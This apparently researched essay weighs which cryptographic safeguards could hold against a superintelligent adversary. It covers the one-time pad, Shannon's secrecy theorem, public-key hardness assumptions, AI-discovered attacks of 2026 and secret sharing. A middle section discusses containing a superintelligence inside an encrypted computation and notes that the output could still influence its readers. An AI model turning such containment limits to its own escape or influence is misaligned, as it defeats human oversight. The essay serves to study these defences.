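# Which safeguards could remain secure against a vastly more capable adversary

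## What it means to be secure against any amount of computing

Cryptography protects information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. Nearly all the cryptography in daily use, including in banking, messaging and software updates, offers computational security, which holds only while some mathematical problem stays too hard to solve. A much smaller family of methods offers information-theoretic security, which holds however much an attacker can compute, because the attacker lacks information that no computation can supply. The difference matters more if the attacker might one day be a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, because nobody can say in advance which mathematical problems it would find hard.

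In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, an essay on their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits. They do not expect perfect containment. The limit that mathematicians understand best dates from the 1940s.

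Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the founding theory of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The cryptographer Diffie (2015) traces both this paper and Shannon's better-known 1948 paper, which founded information theory, to a classified report Shannon wrote in 1945. In the 1949 paper, Shannon assumed that the enemy has any equipment needed to intercept and record the signal, so that only the meaning of the message is hidden. He set aside methods that conceal the existence of a message as "primarily a psychological problem".

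### What an attacker may have more of

In the usual textbook setup, Alice uses a secret key she shares with Bob to turn a message into a ciphertext, which she sends to him and which Eve, an eavesdropper, also sees. Cryptographers assume that Eve knows the method but not the key, a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Rosulek, in Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, defends the rule on the practical grounds that methods are hard to keep secret and that somebody has to invent a new one if the old one leaks, whereas Alice and Bob can easily replace a key.

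Information-theoretic proofs assume a stronger Eve, the unbounded adversary. Lecture slides from MIT define her as an arbitrary algorithm with unlimited computation that knows Alice and Bob's procedures and sees the ciphertexts on the channel. She does not know the key or Alice and Bob's private random choices, and in the basic version she cannot modify the ciphertexts. Only her computation is unbounded, and the proofs do not cover an Eve with more access than this.

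A more capable attacker could have four kinds of advantage, which are easy to confuse. Computing power is the number of steps the attacker can carry out. Mathematical insight is the ability to find a method that needs fewer steps. Information is what the attacker knows about the message or the key. Physical or social access is the ability to touch the equipment, measure it, or talk somebody into helping.

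| If the attacker gains | Computational security | Information-theoretic security |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Holds up to a stated amount of work | Holds |
| Mathematical insight | May fail, since no proof rules out a faster method | Holds |
| Information about the message from elsewhere | Ciphertext adds nothing the attacker can feasibly extract | Ciphertext adds nothing |
| Information about the key | Weakens or fails | Weakens or fails |
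| Physical or social access | Outside the guarantee | Outside the guarantee |

No amount of computing power or insight helps an attacker break information-theoretic security. However, such security protects no better than an ordinary cipher against an attacker who steals the key or bribes the recipient.

### Security that rests on a hard problem

Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it requires at least some number N of operations. Katz and Lindell, in *Perfectly Secret Encryption* and the next chapter of their textbook, also include probability, calling a scheme (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for time t can break it with probability greater than ε.

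They illustrate this with an attacker who can do no better than try keys one after another. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a search of t steps succeeds with probability about t/2ⁿ. Trying every 60-bit key would take a 4 GHz desktop processor about nine years, but the fastest supercomputer at the time they wrote only about a minute. At 80 bits the supercomputer would need about two years. At 128 bits, a length they recommend as sensible, the search would take 2⁴⁸ times longer, about 500 trillion years. Even a machine a billion times faster would need half a million years, so raw computing power is not much of a threat to a key of reasonable length.

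The weakness is the assumption that the attacker can do no better. Stinson's definition refers to the best algorithm, which may be one that nobody has found yet. Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, observed that no one had proved any computational problem to be hard in a reasonable model of computation, so the computational security of every practical system relied on an unproven assumption. Bitansky (2026), in *Introduction to Cryptography*, lecture notes for a course at New York University, describes the same situation. A proof would have to settle more than whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People, and lately AI systems, do find faster methods for particular problems.

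### The one-time pad by hand

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. It is simple enough to do by hand on paper. The telegraph engineer Gilbert Vernam patented it in 1919, though Rosulek notes evidence that Frank Miller had invented it in 1882.

Take the four-bit message 1011 and the key 0110. Alice compares them position by position, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. This operation has the name exclusive-or and the symbol ⊕:

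1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

Bob receives 1101 and applies the same key in the same way, which undoes the change: 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011.

Eve has seen 1101. Suppose she tries every key there is. With four bits there are only 16:

| Key tried | Message | Key tried | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 | 1000 | 0101 |
| 0001 | 1100 | 1001 | 0100 |
| 0010 | 1111 | 1010 | 0111 |
| 0011 | 1110 | 1011 | 0110 |
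| 0100 | 1001 | 1100 | 0001 |
| 0101 | 1000 | 1101 | 0000 |
| 0110 | 1011 | 1110 | 0011 |
| 0111 | 1010 | 1111 | 0010 |

Trying every key gives Eve all 16 possible messages, each exactly once. The true message is among them, but she could have written out the same list before intercepting anything. Rosulek sets students an exercise on the flawed argument that an attacker can try every key and stop at the correct one. The argument fails because Eve has no way to recognise the correct key.

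Eve cannot identify the right key by looking for real language, because although most wrong keys produce gibberish, some produce sensible messages. In an example from *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, the key JHECNISMAXAE turns "attack at dawn" into JAXCPSSFDXWR. There are about 9 × 10¹⁶ keys of that length. One of them, CMMZAEAXKPIE, decrypts the same ciphertext to "hold position". Every other twelve-letter sentence, in any language that uses the alphabet, also has a key that produces it, so Eve learns only the length of the message.

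Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy makes this exact. Write M for the message and C for the ciphertext. A cipher is perfectly secret if, for every message m, every ciphertext c that can occur, and any prior beliefs about what Alice might send,

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

The left side is the probability that Eve should give to message m after seeing the ciphertext, and the right side is the probability she gave it before. Suppose she believes that Alice will send 1011, meaning "attack", with probability 0.7, or 0001, meaning "don't attack", with probability 0.3, and then sees the ciphertext 1101. For each message, exactly one key produces 1101. Alice picked her key uniformly from 16, so the chance of getting 1101 was 1/16 whichever message she sent. Bayes' rule gives "attack" a probability of (0.7 × 1/16) / (0.7 × 1/16 + 0.3 × 1/16), which is still 0.7. The same proof works for messages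 of any length n in bits, because exactly one key, K = M ⊕ C, links each message to each ciphertext, and that key has probability 1/2ⁿ. Seeing the ciphertext therefore doesn't change the probability Eve should give to any message.

An equivalent definition uses a game. Eve chooses two messages of equal length, Alice tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and Eve guesses which it was. Under perfect secrecy, Eve wins with probability exactly 1/2, however much she computes. Under statistical secrecy, she wins with probability at most 1/2 + ε for some tiny ε, again however much she computes, so this is also information-theoretic security. Under computational secrecy, the limit is also 1/2 + ε, but it holds only if Eve is restricted to a feasible amount of computation.

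### Why the key must be so long

The pad is inconvenient because its key must be as long as the message, and Shannon proved that no perfectly secret cipher can avoid this. Suppose Alice had used a three-bit key for her four-bit message. Eve could try all eight keys on the ciphertext and get at most eight messages. She would then have learned something, because she could rule out at least eight of the 16 possible messages. In general, a cipher with fewer keys than messages cannot be perfectly secret. Katz and Lindell mention that people occasionally announce ciphers with short keys and the full security of the pad, and Shannon's proof shows that all such claims are false.

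Shannon's own version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A uniformly random four-bit string has an entropy of 4 bits. Eve's uncertainty between "attack" at 0.7 and "don't attack" at 0.3 comes to about 0.88 bits. The theorem is that perfect secrecy requires

H(K) ≥ H(M),

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and H(M) that of the message. The reason takes three steps:

1. Anyone who has the ciphertext and the key can work out the message. Given the ciphertext, then, the message cannot be more uncertain than the key: H(M | C) ≤ H(K | C).
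2. Seeing the ciphertext can never make the key more uncertain on average, so H(K | C) ≤ H(K).
3. Perfect secrecy means that seeing the ciphertext leaves the message as uncertain as before, so H(M | C) = H(M).

Together, these give H(M) ≤ H(K). The key must be at least as uncertain as the message, because only Eve's ignorance of the key keeps her from learning about the message.

*Error Free Perfect Secrecy Systems* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2012) shows that when the key is independent of the ciphertext, the key's entropy must be at least the logarithm of the number of possible messages, however lopsided their probabilities. Compressing predictable messages before encryption does not lower this minimum. Alice's choice between "attack" and "don't attack" therefore requires a full bit of key rather than 0.88 bits.

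Settling for statistical secrecy doesn't help much either. Bitansky proves that if the key is even seven bits shorter than the message, there are two messages that an unbounded attacker can tell apart more than 99 percent of the time. The attack takes about 2ⁿ steps for an n-bit key, which is too many for any real computer when n is 256. Ordinary encryption uses one short key for gigabytes of data, so the ciphertext contains enough information to distinguish the messages, and they are protected only by the amount of computing needed to extract it.

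### What the proof takes for granted

Every security proof has trust assumptions, the conditions it takes as given. The one-time pad's security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, but it does depend on all of the following.

The proof assumes that the key is random, with every key equally likely. Suppose a faulty generator produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The key 0000 is then about five times as likely as 1111, so the message 1101 is about five times as likely as 0010 to produce the ciphertext 1101. An unbounded attacker can exploit any bias, however slight. Maurer counts the key's randomness as an assumption about the physical world, since keys must be independent of everything the adversary already knows. Computational ciphers need random keys just as much.

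**The key must be used only once.** If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, Eve can combine the ciphertexts to cancel the key, leaving M ⊕ M′, which shows exactly where the messages differ. If the messages are in ordinary language, that can be enough to recover both, as happened to Soviet traffic in the VENONA project.

Bob must get the key without Eve seeing it. According to Katz and Lindell, the line between the White House and the Kremlin was encrypted with one-time pads during the Cold War, and trusted couriers carried the keys in briefcases. If Alice and Bob start with no shared secret and Eve hears everything they exchange, they cannot agree on a key that is secure against an unbounded adversary.

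Maurer describes a way for Alice and Bob to agree on a secret key without trusting a courier. A satellite broadcasts random bits, which everybody receives with some errors, and Alice and Bob distil a key from them by public discussion. This works even when their own reception is wrong 49.9 percent of the time and Eve's only 0.1 percent, as long as Eve's reception is not perfect. The method therefore relies on a limit on Eve's antenna, and a highly capable adversary might well build a better one.

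**Intact endpoints.** The proof assumes that Eve can't interfere with the encryption and sees only the ciphertext. Rosulek lists ways this assumption can fail. Eve might measure how long the encryption took or how much power the processor drew; cryptographers call such an unintended signal a side channel. She might also influence the choice of key or trick Alice into running a different program. In any of these cases the pad may still be safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also doesn't address whether Eve can see that Alice is writing to Bob.

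These conditions are what matter against a superhuman attacker, since extra computation doesn't help it. Some seem checkable, such as whether Alice destroys each page of a pad after use. Others, above all that a working device leaks nothing, are claims about the physical world that nobody can prove in the way Shannon proved the theorem.

### Hiding a message and protecting it from change

The pad's guarantee also does not cover tampering. Suppose an attacker changes the last bit of the ciphertext in transit, from 1101 to 1100. Bob decrypts it with the key 0110 and reads 1010 instead of Alice's 1011, with no sign that anything has changed. The attacker can do this without knowing the message or the key, and perfect secrecy still holds.

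Protection against this is called authentication, and it too has an information-theoretic form, which requires additional key. It cannot be perfect, because a forger can always guess. Maurer shows that with a key of entropy H(K), some forger succeeds with probability at least 2^(−H(K)/2). In effect, half the key protects against invented messages and the other half against altered ones. A known scheme reaches this limit for short messages. For Alice's four bits it would use eight bits of key and leave a forger one chance in 16, while a 128-bit key could at best reduce the chance to 2⁻⁶⁴. Long messages need little extra key, because the key need grow only with the logarithm of the message's length. The guarantee is statistical, and more computing power does not improve the forger's odds.

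### Keeping a secret and restraining an agent

Secrecy and authentication both concern messages, which are also the AI's target in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's illustration. Alice and Bob want to communicate, and an AI named "AIvan" tries to intercept their messages. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders add layers of protection until they fall back on a one-time pad made from true randomness. AIvan has the same role as Eve, the eavesdropper, and Shannon's theorem applies to it as it would to anyone else.

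Many fears about superintelligence concern what an AI might do while people are running it, such as send instructions, write code or persuade somebody. Shannon's condition compares what an observer believes before and after seeing a ciphertext. It doesn't limit what the observer can do, and an AI may be able to cause harm without learning any secret.

The post *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes that any superintelligence people do run should run inside an encrypted computation. When a reader asked why anyone would run an AI whose workings they cannot see, the author replied that the box was meant to keep the AI from automatically destroying the world, not to make it useful. In a later exchange about how much output the box might release, the author thought 2¹⁶ bits, or 8,192 characters of plain text, was too much. Perfect secrecy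 can protect what happens inside such a box, but somebody has to read the output, and theorems about ciphertexts don't limit how that output affects the reader.

A secret can still restrain an agent if the action is impossible without it. Nobody can read a file encrypted with a one-time pad unless they have the pad. A secret vault code offers weaker protection, because an intruder who never learns the code can drill through the door or talk the guard into opening it.

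*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a provable defence must assume something the attacker cannot change, such as a tamper-proof component or a hard mathematical problem, and that it is unclear what this could be for AI agents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) proposes to fill part of this gap with games like the one Eve plays, which test both whether a system behaves correctly in ordinary use and whether it withstands manipulation. The adversary in those games has bounded computing power, so even complete success would give AI agents computational security, not the kind Shannon proved for messages.

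## How computational cryptography has held up against people and AI

The one-time pad is of little use to strangers because they share no key. Websites, messaging apps and software companies deal with strangers, so they rely on public-key cryptography, which offers only computational security. Every public-key scheme depends on a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem in a feasible time. People have overturned some of these assumptions, and in 2026 AI systems weakened several more, including at least one behind cryptography now in use.

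The best-known public-key scheme is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. Bob picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product as part of his public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to Bob, and he can decrypt it because he knows the primes. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes some searching. For the much larger numbers in real keys, the search would take trillions of years on ordinary computers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). A related technique, the digital signature, lets Bob mark a file with his private key so that anyone can use his public key to check that it came from him.

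### Why no public-key scheme has an unconditional proof

An unbounded adversary can break any public-key encryption scheme. Eve knows the algorithm Bob used to generate his keys, so in principle she can go through every pair it might have produced until she finds one containing his public key. The search is finite, though no real computer could finish it. Public-key encryption therefore cannot have information-theoretic security, and the most anyone could prove is that Eve has no shortcut.

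Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Eve can quickly check whether a candidate private key fits Bob's public key, so if P equalled NP, she could also find the key efficiently.

A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to secure the scheme. Some problems would then have hard instances, but these might be rare cases that nobody knows how to find. Bob needs a problem that is hard nearly every time he generates a key at random. Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on a randomly chosen input. If one-way functions exist, then P and NP differ, but the converse may not hold. Public-key encryption also needs a trapdoor, a piece of extra information that lets Bob reverse the function while reversing it remains infeasible for everyone else.

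Cryptographers can prove a reduction, a theorem that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some well-studied problem. A 2012 paper by Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev gave one for an encryption method based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their proof assumes that certain problems are hard on ideal lattices, a kind with extra algebraic structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objects that earlier attacks had damaged ideal lattices so badly that no expert would now rely on them as a foundation. Even if the objection is right, the proof remains valid, but it supports the method's security only to the extent that its assumption is credible.

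### Minicrypt and Cryptomania

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems turn out to be hard. In Algorithmica, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Heuristica, hard instances exist but rarely come up. In Pessiland, hard instances come up often, but nobody can generate one together with its answer, so there are no one-way functions. Computational cryptography fails in all three, leaving only information-theoretic methods such as the one-time pad.

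In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Alice and Bob could meet once, agree on a short key and safely encrypt gigabytes with it. They could also sign software updates that anyone could check, because digital signatures require only one-way functions. But if they had never met, they could not agree on a secret while Eve listened, as they could in Cryptomania.

The world looks like Cryptomania, where secure public-key encryption is possible, because several public-key schemes still have no known efficient attack. It might instead be Minicrypt, where such encryption is impossible, with the algorithm that breaks these schemes still undiscovered. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus among cryptographers and complexity theorists that it is one of these two. An AI that found the algorithm would reveal that the world had always been Minicrypt, and that an eavesdropper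 who knew the algorithm could have broken these schemes all along.

### What people broke first

In 1994, Peter Shor undermined the main public-key schemes by finding an efficient way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to use his method on real keys, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Cryptographers therefore began to design post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that are supposed to be hard for quantum computers too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, has run public competitions to choose among them.

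One candidate, SIKE, relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves. It passed NIST's early rounds, but in 2022 researchers broke it with an attack that ran in about an hour on an ordinary PC. The competition had worked as intended, since no NIST standard used SIKE, but several years of expert review had missed the attack.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

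The first was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's review. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to match up two descriptions of the same lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether anyone could efficiently find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one, and developed and checked an attack based on it, in about 60 hours. The person overseeing the work had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices.

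The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering a HAWK-256 key this way takes a few hours. For the larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) gives estimates that fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, both still far too many to carry out. Anthropic described this as halving the effective key size, although the exponents fell by only 28 to 41 percent across the three versions. Larger keys would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. No deployed system used HAWK. The company newsletter qtonicquantum reports that the designers, who had known of the attack since June, withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public.

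The second attack was on a shortened version of AES, the symmetric cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that now protects most of the world's encrypted data. Both sides hold the same short key, and AES scrambles data by repeating an operation called a round. AES-128 has ten rounds. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the key's owner must first encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing, or some 6 × 10³² bytes. The result weakened an assumption about the strength of seven-round AES, which nobody uses. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, considers the faster attack a modest improvement on work from 2013 and thinks the HAWK attack is much more important.

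In August, researchers announced an attack on McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, which hides its private key in the structure of an error-correcting code. McEliece had withstood nearly 50 years of attempts and reached the final round of NIST's evaluation. AI Frontiers reports that, by preliminary estimates, the computation needed to find the key falls below NIST's security thresholds, and that the researchers acknowledged help from AI in their proof. The lowest of those thresholds corresponds to searching for a 128-bit AES key, so a scheme can fall short of it and still be far beyond any practical attack. As of the report, nobody had recovered a key from a system in use.

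### A refuted hypothesis and four lattice papers

In October AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a hardness assumption that Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent but not stop it from growing in proportion to n.

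OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by publishing an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali that aimed for simplicity. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler proof. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so refuting it does not show that P = NP.

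The result also gave attackers no new method they could use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Although an assumption researchers had built on for 27 years was false, real 3-SAT problems were as hard to solve as before.

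Anthropic's four papers of 30 November were similar but came closer to deployed systems. They report results found by an internal Claude model on the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. Both standards use module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes the schemes more efficient. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

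Quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, a problem of size 1,024 takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps if the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, but only 2¹⁰⁰ if it grows as n^(log n). Doubling the size raises these figures to 2²⁰⁴⁸ and 2¹²¹. Defenders who enlarge their lattices would therefore gain far less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack than they had expected.

With constants included, however, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards, according to Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers. Earlier attacks take vastly fewer operations and are still impractical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by adding structured components of a fixed size, 256, whereas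 the new speedup appears as the components grow.

The attack broke no deployed system, but the review group expects others to improve it soon and does not know whether the improvements will threaten real keys. The group reports that Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern of structured ones. Other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers. Their improvement is slight and also concerns how the attack's running time grows with problem size.

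Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM, one of these standards, already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. Browsers usually combine it with an older algorithm, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

### Weaknesses that nobody has published

A more serious disclosure came on 2 December, when ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for national cyber policy, signals intelligence and infrastructure protection, jointly announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, as calling such a warning from the NSA "quite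 rare".

The NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum schemes faster. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency told them to remove several methods not approved for government use, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Its guidance did not describe these methods as broken. The agency left the lattice standards in place and suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

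NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to speed up their migration, starting with high-risk systems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST named no algorithm and seemed to be discussing only the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures.

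Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Some cryptographers suspect, based on what the NSA chose to flag, that the weaknesses affect a widely used type of elliptic curve, but neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed this.

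So nobody outside a small group can say which assumption weakened or by how much. This is still the most important AI result on cryptography so far, because it concerns systems in use. The companies' remark that the weaknesses "have always existed" is also relevant to every other scheme, because until 2026 defenders of the affected cryptography could have cited its long survival as evidence that it was sound.

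The remedy is the migration to post-quantum cryptography, which was already under way because of quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for it in October. A presidential order of June 2026 requires US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole migration by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Migrating does not protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded.

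### Why ciphers and hash functions have less to exploit

All the schemes that lost ground at full size in 2026 were public-key schemes. Symmetric ciphers lost ground only in shortened versions, as Anthropic's July results show:

| Cipher | Rounds in full | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | Impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
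| LEA | 24 | 13 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts, 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of plaintexts, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

Hash functions reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint and are closely related to symmetric ciphers. Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold against two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon.

The usual explanation is that public-key schemes need more structure than symmetric ciphers. They require a mathematical object that is easy to compute with but hard to reverse without a secret trapdoor, and people have found only a handful of these. The regularities that make the trapdoor possible also give an attacker something to exploit, as the symmetry in HAWK's lattice did. A symmetric cipher needs no trapdoor, so its designer can mix the data in as disorderly a way as the hardware allows. If an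 attack comes too close to breaking the cipher, the designer can add rounds or lengthen the key, which makes it modestly slower.

Quantum computers show the same contrast. Shor's algorithm exploits the regular structure of multiplication and breaks RSA completely. The best general quantum method for searching through keys, which Lov Grover published in 1996, only reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2), so doubling the key length restores the margin. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better without using the cipher's internal structure. An insightful attacker would use that structure, and no theorem rules out a pattern there that everyone has missed. The LEA result illustrates the risk, since it reduced an attack that had needed 2⁸⁶ steps to an hour's work. Eleven further rounds still protect the full cipher, and although that margin is comfortable by current standards,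 nobody has proved that it is enough.

### More testing, or fewer schemes left to test

Green argues in the same post that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time. Governments and companies are replacing their public-key schemes, and any flaw that AI finds in a candidate will not reach users. People will be able to trust the surviving schemes more than if only a few human specialists had tested them. HAWK fits this account well, and so do the November papers, since the review group took them as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. AI could also help design stronger ciphers.

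AI Frontiers takes the more pessimistic view that the world may turn out to be Minicrypt, because any structure regular enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be regular enough to let an eavesdropper recover it. Cryptanalysis suits AI because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, which gives a clear training signal, and because developers can set graded exercises by weakening a cipher and then strengthening it again. Human effort has also been limited. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers and perhaps a few hundred for any one branch of post-quantum work. Green found the HAWK attack worrying because it used well-known tools that people had not applied thoroughly.

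The published attacks do not yet point to a general failure. The HAWK attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes, the quantum algorithm does not work on unstructured lattices, and the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. Ending public-key encryption altogether would require an attack on every scheme, including those not yet invented.

AI Frontiers makes a second argument that assumes much less. NIST estimates that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If AI systems broke schemes faster than that, people would always be relying on a broken one, even if a secure one existed. This danger seems more pressing because it requires only a continuation of what happened in 2026. The review group's advice, which addresses this danger, is to build systems in which engineers can swap one scheme for another quickly, standardise more schemes with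 different foundations, and combine schemes. Combining schemes protects against separate failures, but not against a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. An example would be the discovery of a fast method for solving every problem with easily checked solutions.

Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that can break today's ciphers much faster than searching for the key, and how much further a superintelligence would get depends on the answer. If there is no such algorithm, a superintelligence would have to search for the key like anyone else, and a long enough key would defeat it. If there is one, decades of human failure to find it are only weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too.

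Past failures to break a cipher are weak evidence of its security, partly because they depend on how hard the attacker tried. In its first runs against AES, Claude stopped searching and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". It found the improved attack after its operator sent a few messages telling it to keep looking for something new. Published results are also a skewed sample, because laboratories and intelligence agencies may keep their best attacks secret and researchers seldom publish failed attempts. The review group has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each, which would at least let outsiders judge how hard the systems have been tested.

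According to Anthropic, language models went in a single year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. Anyone planning for a much stronger attacker has reason to expect more public-key schemes to fail and to trust symmetric ciphers with long keys more. This is a judgement about likelihood, and those ciphers are still only computationally secure.

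AI Frontiers recommends building for Minicrypt now. People would exchange keys in person or receive them on something like a SIM card, and a trusted intermediary would supply a fresh key for each connection. A single intermediary could read everything, so the article proposes splitting the role among several providers in different countries, for example five, with at least three needed to reconstruct a key.

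## What is proved about splitting a secret or a decision among several holders

AI Frontiers' plan to let any three of five providers reconstruct a key depends on secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a set number of them can recover it and fewer reveal nothing. Its security is information-theoretic, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power who steals two of the five shares learns nothing about the key from them.

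*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a mathematics textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open and everyone else can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir wanted to give a number, such as a safe combination or a cryptographic key, the same protection much more efficiently. Keeping extra copies of a cryptographic key guards against loss but gives thieves more places to look. If the owner splits the key among nine people so that any five can recover it, the key survives the loss of any four shares, and a thief who then takes four of the remaining five learns nothing about it.

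### Hiding a number on a line

Two points fix a straight line, while a single point lies on many. Shamir's scheme puts the secret where a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder another point on that line. Thresholds above two need a curve instead. To split a secret s among n holders so that any k can recover it, a dealer takes these steps:

1. Choose a prime number p larger than both s and n, and do all arithmetic modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
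2. Draw k − 1 numbers a₁, …, aₖ₋₁ at random, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to p − 1.
3. Form the polynomial q(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, and privately give holder 1 the value q(1), holder 2 the value q(2), and so on.

When k holders pool their shares, exactly one polynomial of this form fits all k points. They work it out and read off q(0), which is s.

For example, a dealer can split the secret 7 among three holders with a threshold of two, working modulo p = 11. The dealer draws the slope 3, so the line is q(x) = 7 + 3x. Holder 1 gets q(1) = 10, holder 2 gets q(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and holder 3 gets q(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

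Holders 1 and 2 recover the secret by subtraction. The line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

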